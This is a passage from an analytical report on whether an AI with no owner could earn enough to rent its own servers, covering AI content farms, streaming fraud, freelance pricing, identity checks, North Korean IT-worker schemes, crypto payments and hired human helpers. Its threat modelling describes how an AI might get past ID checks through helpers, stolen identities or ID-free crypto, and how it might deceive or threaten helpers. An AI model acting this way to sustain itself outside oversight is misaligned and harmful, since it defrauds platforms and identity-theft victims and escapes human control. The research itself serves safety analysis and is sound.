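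An agent could mass-produce pages, but it would struggle to find readers for them. *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes a site that received more than 29,000 requests in its first 12 hours from GPTBot, the program OpenAI uses to collect web pages. Advertisers have no reason to pay for those visits. According to Joey's *I Published 35 SEO Blog Articles as an AI Agent*, an agent whose operator had told it to make $1,000 had products to sell but no audience, so it wrote 35 articles in under 48 hours.

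### AI news sites

Some AI-written websites attract readers and advertisers. NewsGuard (2026), a company that rates news sites, had found 3,006 "AI content farms" by March 2026, more than twice as many as a year earlier. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues) gives the same total as of March 17. NewsGuard was then finding 300 to 500 new sites a month, a pace that would bring the total to between 5,500 and 7,300 by December.

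NewsGuard counts a site only if AI produced a substantial part of its content, the site does not clearly disclose this, and an average reader would assume that people wrote it. An ownerless AI running such a site would be hiding what it is, so its income would be gray-market at best. The count leaves out AI-written sites that disclose this, so it can't be used to judge how well an honest one would do.

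*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports that the French journalist Jean-Marc Manach has identified more than 15,000 AI news sites in French alone. Fewer than 300 operators run most of them, an average of at least 25 sites each. Many of the sites copy or rewrite real journalism to get into Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles. Jordaan reports that AI-generated fake news reaches millions of people and earns significant advertising revenue. However, a change in Google's recommendations could cut many of these sites off from their readers at once.

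Advertisers often do not know that they are paying for such sites. NewsGuard reports that ads for Expedia, AT&T and other large companies appeared beside a false story about Coca-Cola threatening to end a Super Bowl sponsorship it did not have. NewsGuard now sells advertisers a constantly updated list of AI content farms to avoid. An agent could start a new site whenever its old one appeared on the list, but it would have to rebuild its readership each time.

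### A video business that makes money

Video provides the best evidence that mass-produced content can make money. In *This 22-year-old college dropout with an AI powered YouTube empire makes $700,000*, Roytburg (2025) profiles Adavia Davis, whose network of channels earns $40,000 to $60,000 a month and costs about $6,500 to run. Fortune, which published the profile, saw records of the payments. Many of the videos serve as background noise, so viewers don't need to watch them closely.

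Davis's business makes a profit of at least $33,500 a month, while an eight-chip server costs about $31,100. A business like this could support an agent with its own weights, or more than a hundred small agents. But Davis employs staff and has been building the business since 2020, while an ownerless AI would start with no subscribers. Magazines also profile the people who succeed, and we can't tell from Davis's income how many others uploaded similar videos and earned nothing.

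### Too many songs for too few listeners

The music service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which on its busiest days is more than half of all new tracks (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1 to 3 percent of plays, and up to 85 percent of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If the share was 85 percent, genuine listening to AI music made up between 0.15 and 0.45 percent of all plays.

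A song costs almost nothing to generate, so the supply can grow much faster than the time people spend listening. New tracks also compete with decades of older music. An honest agent would need 2,000 plays a day to earn $10, and its songs would compete with the 90,000 other AI tracks released every day.

Most listeners cannot tell AI music from human music. In a 2025 survey for Deezer, 97 percent of people failed to do so in a test with two AI songs and one real one. AI songs also reach people who are not looking for them. Wendel's *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists, although 74 percent of streaming users in the survey thought they had none. Michigan Public's *AI-generated music is here to stay* (2025) reports that a band's generic psychedelic rock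 appeared in Spotify's personalized recommendations in 2025. An agent's songs could reach listeners the same way, with luck, but a track in a playlist earns half a cent per play.

Deezer has made such luck less likely. It keeps tracks it identifies as AI-generated out of its recommendations, and it had removed more than 42 million of them by August 2026. It has also promised a setting that hides AI music from search results, which 41 percent of streaming users say they would like. Since July 2026, Deezer has been deleting AI tracks used for fraud and those nobody has played for at least six months (PCWPlus, *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket*; Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). An agent can therefore no longer upload a million songs there and wait indefinitely for somebody to find them.

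The 85 percent figure is a maximum, and it comes from Deezer, which has a commercial interest in the problem because it licenses its detection technology to other companies. It is also a share of plays, not of money, since Deezer pays no royalties on plays it identifies as fake. Fraudsters make money only from the fake plays a service fails to catch, and in one case the services missed them for years.

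### The prosecution of Michael Smith

Streaming services typically divide a pool of money according to each song's share of plays:

**payment = royalty pool × (plays of your songs ÷ all plays)**

Suppose the pool is $1 million and real listeners play songs 200 million times. Each thousand plays then earns $5. If someone adds 2 million fake plays, that person collects about $9,900. The service still pays out $1 million, so all of that money comes from the other artists.

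Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, made money from mass-produced songs on a large scale from 2017 to 2024. He used thousands of automated accounts to play songs "generally created" with AI, according to *Music Streaming Fraudster Gets 18 Months in Prison* (Cowen, 2026). He ran as many as 10,000 accounts at a time, according to *Man used AI songs and 10,000 bots to collect $8M* (Compton, 2026). He needed many songs because a streaming service would notice an implausible number of plays of one song. Prosecutors said that he used AI to create hundreds of thousands of tracks. The invented artists had names such as "Calvinistic Dust" and "Camel Edible" (The Washington Times, 2026).

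The accounts generated 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026). At $5 per thousand, those plays would have been worth about $400,000. But early that year, the Mechanical Licensing Collective, a nonprofit that distributes some US royalties, had flagged the fraud and stopped its payments, according to AI Musicpreneur.

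Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64, The Music Network reports. On October 6, a federal judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), prosecutors call this case the department's first criminal prosecution over AI-assisted streaming fraud.

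The money averages about $1.2 million a year, enough to rent three of our eight-chip servers. An agent would need about 230 million real plays a year to earn that honestly at the same rate per play. The 2024 indictment alleged that Smith worked with a music publicist, a promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, according to Lewis Silkin (2024), a law firm. An AI could now generate the songs without help from a music company. Smith had a supply of up to 10,000 songs a month, according to AI Musicpreneur, and Deezer now receives that many AI tracks in less than three hours.

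### What platforms refuse to pay for

The large platforms generally allow AI content but restrict copying and mass production. In July 2025, YouTube renamed its policy on repetitious videos "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced material. A channel that breaks the policy can lose its advertising income. YouTube still pays for videos made with AI if they are original and differ enough from one another.

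In the same month, Meta announced that Facebook accounts that repeatedly reuse other people's videos, photos or text would temporarily lose access to its payment programs and have their posts shown to fewer people. An agent could avoid breaking this rule by generating its own material, but if it rewrote other people's posts, it could not count on being paid.

Since March 2024, Google's search rules have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages, whether written by people or software, mainly to manipulate search rankings rather than help readers. Google can rank such pages lower or remove them from its results, which takes away their readers. Its advertising rules also exclude pages with little or no valuable content. A 60,000-page site built for $10 would probably violate both sets of rules.

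Amazon is more permissive and does not refuse royalties just because an AI wrote the book. Since 2023, it has required self-publishing authors to tell the company when a book contains AI-generated text or images, and it has limited how many new titles each account can publish per day, initially to three. An agent that published three ebooks a day would have about 270 after three months, and each would need to sell about once every eight weeks for the agent to earn its $10 a day.

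LinkedIn, where Benavides reported the $200, added a button in July 2026 that lets users mark a post as "seems like AI slop". About a million people have clicked it, according to Fortune (2026). These reports could make AI posts easier to find than software alone would, although people will also flag some human writing.

These rules make a high-volume strategy harder for an honest agent. It can publish fewer, better pieces, but it then gives up volume, its main advantage over a human writer. It would also need an account that passes the platform's identity checks.

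### When gray content becomes fraud

Suppose an agent releases a song, labels it as AI-generated and earns royalties because people enjoy it. That is honest income if the service's rules allow it. If the agent credits the song to an invented human band, the royalties are gray-market income, though real people still hear music they like. If it then runs fake accounts to play the song, the income is fraud, because the service pays royalties for listeners who do not exist. An agent with an unsuccessful song could commit this fraud without a new product or payment account.

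Whether selling a book is gray-market or fraud depends on what the buyer is paying for. A book of crossword puzzles under a made-up author's name is gray-market if the puzzles work, since few buyers care who wrote them. A memoir by an invented cancer survivor is fraud, because readers are paying for a true story. It is also fraud for an agent to sell a medical guide as based on an imaginary doctor's experience, even if most of the advice is correct.

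An agent can use affiliate links to deceive readers without deceiving the company that pays the commission. It can honestly compare the published specifications of two vacuum cleaners and earn $2 when a reader buys one. If it instead invents a six-month test and the vacuum cleaner is much worse than described, the shop still makes a real sale, but the reader has paid for a product they were misled about.

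## Would any profit remain when everyone can rent the same AI?

If an AI with no owner can do a job well, so can anyone who rents an equally good model. Those rivals also have reviews, contracts and bank accounts. As they undercut one another, the price of the job falls toward the cost of running the model. An ownerless AI has that cost and several others, so it would start to lose money while its lawful rivals were still profitable. Data from freelance platforms show demand and pay falling, but slowly and not for every kind of work.

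### A price, a cost and an added cost

Let P be the price of a job, c the cost of the computing needed to complete it, and a the extra cost of having no owner. Then

**lawful seller's profit = P − c**

**ownerless AI's profit = P − c − a**

The extra cost arises because a hosting company may shut down the AI's server halfway through a job, or a platform may close the AI's account, so that it has to build up a new one. The AI also can't take a client to court for refusing to pay, and without reviews it has to send more proposals to win each job.

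Suppose a small website repair takes $20 of computing, including failed attempts. The ownerless AI would also lose $2 per job to interrupted work, $3 to replacing lost accounts, $2 to unpaid bills and $3 to extra proposals, so a is $10.

| Price of the repair | Lawful seller's profit | Ownerless AI's profit |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $80 | $70 |
| $40 | $20 | $10 |
| $30 | $10 | $0 |
| $25 | $5 | −$5 |
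| $20 | $0 | −$10 |

At $30, the AI breaks even, but it can't save for a bad month or pay for a copy. The lawful seller makes $10 at that price and can afford to charge less. If a were zero, the AI could survive at $20, so the added cost does more than competition alone to put it out of business.

Economic theory gives some support to the idea that prices will fall this far. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models a future economy in which computing can do all valuable work. In the model, wages converge to the opportunity cost of the computing needed to do a person's work, which is what that computing could earn elsewhere. That may be a lot of money if chips are scarce, but an AI that rents its chips would have to pay it to their owner.

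Xu and Shulman (2021), in *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, were more optimistic about a rogue AI's finances. In their scenario, the AI is a copy of a model that cost a trillion dollars to train, and it can sell its own weights to a rival company. They assumed that a second seller would halve the available profits. A commenter, Ben Pace, objected that two sellers can keep undercutting each other until the price falls to the cost of production. Xu agreed that theory predicts this, but had looked briefly for data and found none. An AI running on open weights is in a weaker position than the one in their scenario, because anyone can download its weights.

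### What happened on Upwork

In *Human Capital, AI, and Labor Commoditization*, UCLA researchers Siddiq and Zhang (2026) tested whether clients have started to treat freelancers as interchangeable. They followed 49,610 Upwork workers, who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026.

They sorted what a client sees into four kinds of information: how workers describe themselves, their education and experience, their reputation on the platform, and their posted hourly rate. For each quarter, they built a statistical model to predict how many contracts each worker would win. They ran it with every combination of the four kinds of information and averaged how much each kind changed the prediction. They then compared how these averages changed across job categories after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. A language model could at least halve the time needed for 80 percent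 of tasks in legal translation and 2 percent in photography.

The table compares the most exposed categories with one that AI does not affect. "Skill signals" combines the first three kinds of information.

| Relative change after ChatGPT | Whole period | April 2025 to March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts won | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skill signals to predicted demand | −7.8% | −10.1% |
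| Contribution of price to predicted demand | +1.1% | +1.8% |
| Demand advantage of workers with strong skill signals | −6.2% | −10.3% |
| Demand advantage of higher-priced workers | −3.2% (not significant) | −7.9% |

So price counts for more than it did and skill for less, but the study does not show that price now counts for more than skill. Part of the fall in the skill signals' contributions is automatic, because all the contributions add up to predicted demand and some had to fall when contracts did. The rise in price's contribution is stronger evidence because it went against that decline. Demand moved toward cheaper workers, so the rise probably doesn't come from clients reading a high rate as a sign of quality.

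We can't tell from the study whether prices fell, because Siddiq and Zhang saw each worker's posted rate only once, in March 2026, and did not use data on what clients paid. They also included only people who had won a contract in 2022, which leaves out all newcomers, and an ownerless AI would be one.

These results both help and hurt such an AI. If reputation matters less, a seller without reviews has a better chance, which lowers a. But clients who care more about price will also push P closer to c. Both shifts are still modest after more than three years.

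### The client as a competitor

A client with a chatbot may not need to hire anyone. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) used spending records from Ramp, which manages business expenses. More than half of the firms that had bought work on online labor marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing there three years later. For each dollar they cut from freelance spending, the firms that had relied most on these marketplaces spent only 3 cents more on OpenAI and Anthropic. The next most reliant group spent 30 cents more.

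By that measure, work that used to cost a client $200 on a platform now costs between $6 and $60 in AI spending. This leaves out the client's staff time, which Stevens could not observe, and some firms may simply have had less work done. But it gives a rough idea of the price an AI freelancer has to compete with, since a client won't pay much more than the cost of doing the job in-house.

AI can push down a freelancer's price even if the client never uses it. For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers in mid-2025. One said that clients justified lower offers by saying, "I can do this with AI, too." Another said local designers had an unwritten rule never to make a logo for less than $5, but by the time of the interview people were charging $1 to $3. That designer blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then AI and template websites. Only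 three of the 30 mentioned price pressure directly, so the interviews show how AI can lower prices but not how often it does.

Figures for whole marketplaces fit this account. Upwork (2026) reports that the number of new contracts for generative AI and creative production rose 90 percent in a year, while earnings per contract fell 13 percent. Total earnings therefore grew by about 65 percent, and a seller who could handle twice as many jobs would have earned more. CFi.CN's *Fiverr二季营收下滑10% AI冲击加速业务转型* (2026) reports that Fiverr, another large marketplace, lost 700,000 active buyers in the year to mid-2026, leaving 2.7 million. Fiverr's chief executive said that AI was automating simple jobs such as writing and translation. Projects worth more than $1,000 in programming, technology and design were still growing.

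*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026) compares what people do in ChatGPT with what clients post on Upwork. Content writing made up 14.5 percent of the sampled ChatGPT conversations but only 1.3 percent of Upwork posts. Over two years, the number of writing posts fell more than twice as fast as posts overall. For 43 of 63 kinds of work, share on Upwork fell if the work was relatively common in ChatGPT and rose if it was relatively rare.

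The other 20 did not, so substitution is only part of the explanation. Web development lost almost 2 percentage points of share between early 2025 and early 2026, the most of any category, although it accounted for less than half a percent of ChatGPT conversations. People may be building websites with other AI tools, which the study did not cover. Whatever the cause, the decline is bad for an agent that relies on checkout repairs for income.

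### Pennies may be enough for a machine

An AI can afford to work for much less than a person, and *Root Cause*, an essay on a personal website, suggests that pennies per job might be enough. At $2 per logo and a 10 percent commission, six logos a day would earn $10.80, which would cover the costs of the $10-a-day agent.

This is a good argument against human competitors. A freelancer who spends an hour supervising the AI on our $20 repair, and values that hour at $20, can't charge less than $40, while the ownerless AI breaks even at $30. But if the freelancer needs only 15 minutes, the minimum price falls to $25 and the ownerless AI loses its advantage.

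Not needing a living wage gives an autonomous AI little advantage over lawful companies that run agents without supervision, because their software doesn't need one either. Qu and colleagues expect self-sustaining agents to push down pay, above all for entry-level and mid-level remote programming, because they can copy themselves cheaply. Lower pay would hurt the agents as well as human workers.

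The added cost also matters more as jobs get smaller. An agent that sent four proposals at $0.50 each to win one $2 logo job would spend the job's entire price on proposals. One of Hasan's designers said small image tasks are now normally free, and an agent can't earn anything from those, however much extra work it does.

### Its own weights, or someone else's computer

An AI that runs its own weights doesn't pay a model seller's profit margin. This could save it money compared with rivals who rent a closed model, although its open-weight model would be weaker. But any company can download the same weights and rent the same server, so the AI gains no advantage over lawful users of open models.

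The $1,037-a-day server may not save the AI money, because it is cheaper than buying tokens from a hosting company only if the AI keeps it very busy. If the AI has a quarter of the work needed to match the hosting company's prices, each token costs it four times what the company charges. A hosting company can fill its servers with many customers' requests, while an AI with few clients pays for idle chips.

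Stolen computing would change the calculation much more. If the AI paid nothing for the $20 of computing in our repair, and its other costs stayed at $10, it would make $10 per job at a price where lawful sellers only broke even. But its other costs would probably rise, because the owner of the machines could notice and cut it off at any time. The owner would also have a reason to report it. If an AI can profit from freelancing only by stealing computing, its profit doesn't show that an AI can support itself through honest work.

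### Slow markets and niches

Prices take time to fall, and an agent can earn money in the meantime. Suppose the price of the website repair starts at $100 and its distance from the $20 cost halves every six months:

**P = $20 + $80 × ½^(months ÷ 6)**

The price reaches $30 after 18 months, and until then the ownerless AI makes a profit. If it discovers this kind of work a year after everyone else, it has only six months of profit left. It could then move to another niche, as long as new ones keep opening.

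This is the most convincing of the replies. The effects Siddiq and Zhang measured were still growing in early 2026, which suggests the market had not yet settled. Some work is also holding its value, including the AI-related projects with larger budgets mentioned earlier. Chin and colleagues put the difference at about 52 percent for fixed-price budgets but only 1.5 percent for hourly rates, so these projects seem to be mainly bigger and would also need more computing.

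But the work that keeps its price tends to be the hardest for an ownerless AI to get. Upwork reports rising earnings for experts who combine AI with knowledge of an established field. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs (2025)* cites an earlier study by Teutloff and colleagues, which found that demand rose for skilled workers in fields that complement AI, such as machine learning, and fell for novices in the same fields. An AI with a new account would look like a novice to clients because it would have no work history.

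Profitable niches also attract competitors. Knowledge at Wharton describes an influx of new freelancers on a leading platform after ChatGPT's release. Copies of a successful agent would compete with one another too. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* explains that if the number of workers grows and the other things they need do not, each additional worker contributes less and wages fall. For freelancing agents, the scarce resource is clients. A niche where clients spend $500 a day could support up to 50 small agents, but it would pay for less than half of one eight-chip server.

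So competition probably leaves room for a few small agents that keep moving between niches. It is a much bigger obstacle to rogue replication, which needs profitable work for many copies.

### Why fraud is less exposed

If better AI halves the cost of a job such as repairing a website, competition passes much of the saving to clients, who can compare offers and choose the cheapest. A fraudster can keep the saving, because the amount stolen depends on what the victim has and believes rather than on what the scam costs to run. Fraudsters also face no competition from law-abiding companies, which are the AI's toughest competitors in honest work.

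Fraudsters still compete with one another for victims. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each scam message costs 1 cent in total and one in 10,000 brings in $500, an average of 5 cents per message. The profit is 4 cents per message. If fraudsters together send five times as many messages and the same number of people fall for them, average revenue drops to 1 cent per message and the profit disappears. People may also become more suspicious, and email filters may improve.

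Other criminals can use the same open-weight models, so an ownerless AI would have no advantage over them in writing convincing messages. It would also have to compete for ways to collect the money, such as money mules (people who receive stolen money in their accounts and pass it on). Like bug hunters who report a flaw someone else has already reported, fraudsters can spend money pursuing a person who has little left to take because another scammer has just taken their savings.

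## How far do identity and payment checks stop an AI from being paid?

An AI could do a job well and still have no way to collect the money, because the largest freelance and bounty platforms require a government photo ID from the people they pay, and an AI with no owner doesn't have one. These checks shut out an honest AI almost completely, but they work less well against a dishonest one. North Korean programmers have held remote jobs under other people's names for years, and the US government says such schemes brought in nearly $800 million in 2024. But those programmers depend on human helpers, and prosecutors treat the scheme as fraud even when the programmers did the work they were hired to do.

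### From the client to the bank

On a freelance platform, the checks can begin before the first client pays. Upwork may ask a new freelancer for a photo ID, a code sent to a phone, and a short video call or photo to match their face to the ID. If the freelancer doesn't respond within seven days, Upwork may put the account on hold. Unverified freelancers can't send proposals, accept direct offers or withdraw their earnings, and in serious cases Upwork may return the money to clients. An agent first asked to verify its identity after finishing a $200 job could lose the $200 even if the client was satisfied with the work.

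An AI would need more than one borrowed document, because the name on the ID has to match both the tax details and the account that receives the money. That account often requires its own identity check. Fiverr's sellers, for example, withdraw through PayPal or another payment company, Payoneer, according to Fiverr's *Withdrawing your earnings & managing payout methods*. PayPal's *How do I confirm my identity?* says customers usually have to upload a government ID and a proof of address less than a year old. Those who refuse may lose the ability to send or receive money.

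Fiverr's *Verifying your identity as a new freelancer* describes checks of the seller's phone number, business details and ID, with a selfie for the ID check. Where Fiverr requires these checks, it keeps a new seller's offers out of its catalog until the seller passes. According to Fiverr's *How to verify your personal and business information*, customers in the European Union may also see professional sellers' names and addresses. Sellers must enter a code sent to their registered phone each time they withdraw money. If Fiverr permanently disables an account, the seller waits 90 days for a link to withdraw the remaining balance, and the $10-a-day agent would need $900 to keep running during that time.

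A website owner meets the checks later. According to Google's *Payment thresholds* page, Google may ask for tax details at sign-up and starts verifying the owner's information at $10 of earnings, but the owner needs $100 for a first payment. At the $2 per thousand views assumed earlier, a site would reach $10 after 5,000 views and $100 after 50,000. Under Google's *Verify your identity using online verification*, ads stop if the owner doesn't submit a photo ID and a video selfie within 45 days. Google also mails a six-digit code to the owner's address, which usually takes three weeks, although it exempts some people who have already passed the online check, according to its *Address verification (PIN) overview*. An agent could therefore build a popular site and show ads on it for weeks before finding that it could not collect the earnings.

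Bug bounties used to work in a similar way, with hunters having to pass an identity check before they could collect a reward. HackerOne now requires the check before hunters can submit a report to a paying program, according to Cyber Security News' *HackerOne Requires ID Verification for Bug Bounty Program Submissions*. Under HackerOne's *ID Verification* rules, hunters must photograph a physical document, and each person can verify only one profile. HackerOne's *Tax Forms* adds that the name on the tax form must match the ID and that hunters may not send their rewards to a third party. Anyone, including an AI, can still submit reports to programs that don't promise payment.

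Bugcrowd, a rival platform, introduced an ID check for its managed bounty programs because people were using new or multiple accounts to get around bans and send poor reports, many written with AI. It also requires senders to pass a human-verification test before every submission, and bans accounts after ten invalid reports. The unfiltered bug-hunting agent from the earlier example, which sent six false reports a month, would reach that limit in its second month.

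Not every bounty requires an identity check. According to its *KYC* page, HackenProof requires one only when a tax resident of the European Union wants to withdraw a reward, a company asks for a check before paying, or a program restricts access to its code. In other cases, an AI might collect a bounty without lying about its identity. The honesty of that income would then depend on whether the program allowed an AI to look for bugs on its own.

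In August 2026, Patrick McKenzie, who writes about banking and payments, received an email whose sender claimed to be an AI agent that could not get paid. The claim is unverified, and a person could easily have written the email. But an honest agent would run into this problem on most of the platforms above.

### Checks that come back

Coinbase, a large centralized crypto exchange, checks customers' identities when they open an account and again from time to time. The table compares its rules with those of the others.

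| Platform | What the person shows | What stops without it | What repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork | Photo ID, phone, sometimes face | Proposals and withdrawals | Identity, periodically |
| Fiverr | Phone, business details, often ID and selfie | Listing in the catalog | Phone code at each withdrawal |
| HackerOne | Photo ID, sometimes selfie, tax form | Paid reports and rewards | ID every year, tax form every three years |
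| Bugcrowd | ID | Reports to managed bounty programs | Human test at each submission |
| Google AdSense | Photo ID, video selfie, often postal code | Ads and payments | Identity, if Google re-reviews the account |
| Coinbase | Photo ID and selfie | Most use of the account | Identity, periodically |

An agent that passes a one-time check can spread the cost of passing it over every later payment. Repeated checks limit how long a false account can last. For example, suppose an agent withdraws $300 a month, enough to cover the small budget, and each month has a 20 percent chance of losing its account to a new check before it can withdraw. On average, it makes 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4 withdrawals, worth $1,200, before the account closes. It then loses the next $300, which is still in the account, along with its reviews.

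Even repeated identity checks show only that somebody with a suitable document was present at the time, not who does the work between checks. A human helper can pass each check and hand the account back to the AI. RepliBench's simulated identity checks therefore measure only part of the problem, because an agent with a willing helper would not have to pass a real check on its own.

Platforms could monitor accounts between checks. Qu and colleagues recommend such measures, including a human in the loop for sensitive actions and tests that tell people from software. Each also inconveniences real customers, which is partly why Bugcrowd limited its ID check to one time.

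### North Korea's remote workers

The closest precedent for an AI working under a false identity is North Korea's use of programmers abroad, who take remote jobs with foreign companies using stolen identities and invented personas. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* reports that the government keeps most of the workers' wages and that the scheme brought in nearly $800 million. That much money would rent more than 2,000 eight-chip servers for a year.

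US officials estimate that about 1,500 of the workers are in China and another 500 elsewhere, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Divided among 2,000 workers, $800 million is $400,000 each, yet the highest individual income that US authorities have described is $300,000 a year. There may be more workers than officials think, or the total may include income besides salaries. The Treasury also accuses the workers of extorting their employers.

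The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes a group that operated from about 2021 to October 2024. It used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million. Its US members kept the employers' laptops at home, in what investigators call a laptop farm, so that overseas workers could operate them and appear to be in the country. They also set up companies with no staff or business to make the workers look legitimate and to receive the money.

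In April 2026, a federal judge sentenced two of these helpers, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, to 108 and 92 months in prison. Eight other defendants were still at large.

Another set of cases followed in October. *Justice Department Announces Coordinated Actions to Combat North Korean Remote IT Worker* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) reports charges against 14 people, two arrests, operations at more than 40 suspected laptop farms in Texas, and the seizure of about 187 devices. *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms responsible for $3 million* (Greig, 2026) reports that the two arrested Americans allegedly helped a group earn over $3 million from about 70 companies between 2019 and 2026. That averages around $430,000 a year, slightly more than it costs to rent one eight-chip server.

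The employers in these cases had good reason to check whom they were hiring. They held interviews, shipped laptops and ran payrolls, so they had far more contact with their workers than a client has with a freelancer who fixes a checkout page. The scheme still fooled them hundreds of times. If an AI could fully imitate the scheme, identity checks would slow the AI down but not stop it.

However, an AI would lack the most valuable part of the scheme, which is access to a job under an acceptable name. Greig quotes an FBI notice warning that North Korean workers increasingly get a job and then pay freelancers in countries such as Pakistan, India and Nigeria a fraction of the salary to do it. They also pay Americans to appear on camera, attend interviews, verify identities and keep laptops connected. The scheme therefore already has plenty of cheap labor, which is what an AI would contribute.

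Getting more identities is also harder than copying software. In the Wang case, $5 million from 80 identities over about three and a half years comes to roughly $18,000 per identity per year. At that rate, an AI would need 21 identities to rent one eight-chip server, and a thousand copies with a server each would need about 21,000. An AI that works quickly could earn more under each identity, and the group probably didn't use every identity for the whole period. But even if each identity brought in ten times as much, a thousand copies would need more than 2,000 people's identities, and someone to handle the checks on each.

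### Real work, criminal charges

The North Korean case is also relevant to the $300 checkout repair that an agent does well under an invented name. That income is gray-market by the two tests used so far, but the law might treat it differently.

The Wangs pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit identity theft. The scheme was also fraud under the two tests, because the employers received work but not what they had agreed to pay for. A company that hires a remote employee chooses a particular person, with a certain background and location, and gives that person access to its systems. The U.S. Department of Justice puts the companies' legal fees, network repairs and other damages at $3 million or more, and one overseas worker gained access to a defense contractor's restricted technical data.

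A freelance client who wants only a working page may not be harmed if an AI builds it. But if the agent opens its account with a real person's stolen identity, that person is a victim however good the code is. Upwork warns that deliberately uploading falsified documents is a crime, so an agent could commit an offense while opening its account, even if it later satisfies every client.

An AI with no legal identity can do little honest work on platforms that check identity. If it tells the platform that it has no ID, it gets no account. If it misleads the platform to get one, its income is gray-market at best, even if it intends to treat clients fairly. If it uses stolen documents or takes a job meant for a specific person, it commits a crime, even if it does the work well.

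### Getting paid in crypto

A cryptocurrency wallet needs no ID, so an agent could avoid these checks if its client paid in cryptocurrency and its suppliers accepted it. OpenRouter accepts cryptocurrency for model access. Qu and colleagues also name AI/ML API, and they see cloud companies beginning to take such payments.

Most agents that use blockchains already pay in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Wu explains that agents need predictable prices, which bitcoin can't provide. Wu also cites an experiment by the Bitcoin Policy Institute, which gave 36 language models 9,000 hypothetical decisions about money without suggesting a currency. The models chose stablecoins for 53 percent of payments and bitcoin for 79 percent of long-term savings. A stablecoin would suit the small agent, since a sharp fall in the value of its savings could leave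 it unable to pay for its server.

Systems such as x402 and Google's AP2, which Qu and colleagues also mention, let software pay without a person involved. They help an agent that already has money and somewhere to keep it, but they don't give it a legal identity or make clients willing to hire a seller that nobody can sue.

The same caution applies to any bank account or card marketed to AI agents. If a person or company passed the identity check, the money is legally theirs and they can close the account, so the agent is back at Level 1, with a sponsor. An ownerless AI would benefit only from an account that required no owner, and a bank that offered one would be giving up the "know your customer" check altogether.

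Crypto rules leave part of this question open. Wu describes US guidance from March 2026 that sorts tokens into five categories, and a European regulation, in operation since late 2024, that classifies them by what they do in practice. Regulators can hold a company responsible for an agent it deploys, but Wu considers it unresolved who is responsible for agents that anonymous developers release on decentralized systems. For now, an ownerless agent is more likely to be restricted when it tries to convert crypto into dollars, because an exchange such as Coinbase limits what customers can do until they have proved who they are. The agent can still spend stablecoins directly with a host that accepts them.

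A shortage of clients is the bigger problem. Businesses that hire through Upwork or HackerOne pay through the platform, which keeps a record of the seller's past work and can step in when something goes wrong. To hire the agent directly, the shop owner would have to obtain $300 in stablecoins and send them to a stranger who has admitted to being an AI with no owner. Nobody can reverse the payment if the page still doesn't work. The owner could insist on paying afterward, but then the agent risks not being paid, and it couldn't sue. They could split the job into small stages, but that would mean more messages and fees.

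Some people would agree to such terms, especially those who already use crypto or like the idea of hiring an independent AI. The small agent needs only one or two such customers a month. Along with trading on decentralized exchanges, this is the clearest way for an ownerless AI to earn honest money, though it seems unlikely to support a thousand copies.

### Hiring a human

An AI that can't pass an identity check could pay a person who can. On RentAHuman, which launched in February 2026, AI agents hire people for tasks in the physical world. Qu and colleagues worry that self-sustaining agents could use such platforms to become employers, including for illegal jobs. Early demand was thin, and a reporter who looked for work there earned nothing (Ars Technica, *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman and didn't make a single*, 2026). But the lack of paying agents in the site's first days doesn't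 show that people would refuse an agent that had money.

Paying a human helper would raise costs proportionally more for a small agent. A helper paid $300 a month to look after an account would double the running costs of the $10-a-day agent but add only 1 percent to those of an agent with its own server. In the Wang case, six US helpers received nearly $700,000, no more than about 14 percent of the total income. An agent that paid helpers 14 percent of its income would have to earn $1,206 a day to cover its server, which costs $1,037 a day.

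The helper would also have a lot of power over the agent. The account is in the helper's name, so the helper could keep the money, and the agent could hardly complain to the police or the platform. North Korean workers have sent hired people to threaten laptop-farm operators in person, according to the FBI notice that Greig quotes. An AI could make threats too, or spread its money across many accounts so that no single theft would ruin it, but either would make the AI easier to notice.

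Some people might help an AI without wages because they believe it deserves its independence, feel sorry for it, or don't realize it is an AI. North Korean workers already look for Americans in financial difficulty and tell them cover stories, such as claiming to be refugees from the war in Ukraine. A persuasive chatbot could hold many such conversations at once. If the helper believes a false story, the AI has deceived the helper as well as the platform, and the helper may be prosecuted for taking part.

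An AI could make the arrangement honest by openly recruiting a helper. HackerOne, for example, requires a human expert behind every automated bug hunter, and a volunteer with the right skills could truthfully fill that role. But the volunteer would then control the income and could stop the work at any time, which would make them nearly the AI's owner.

### A company with nobody behind it

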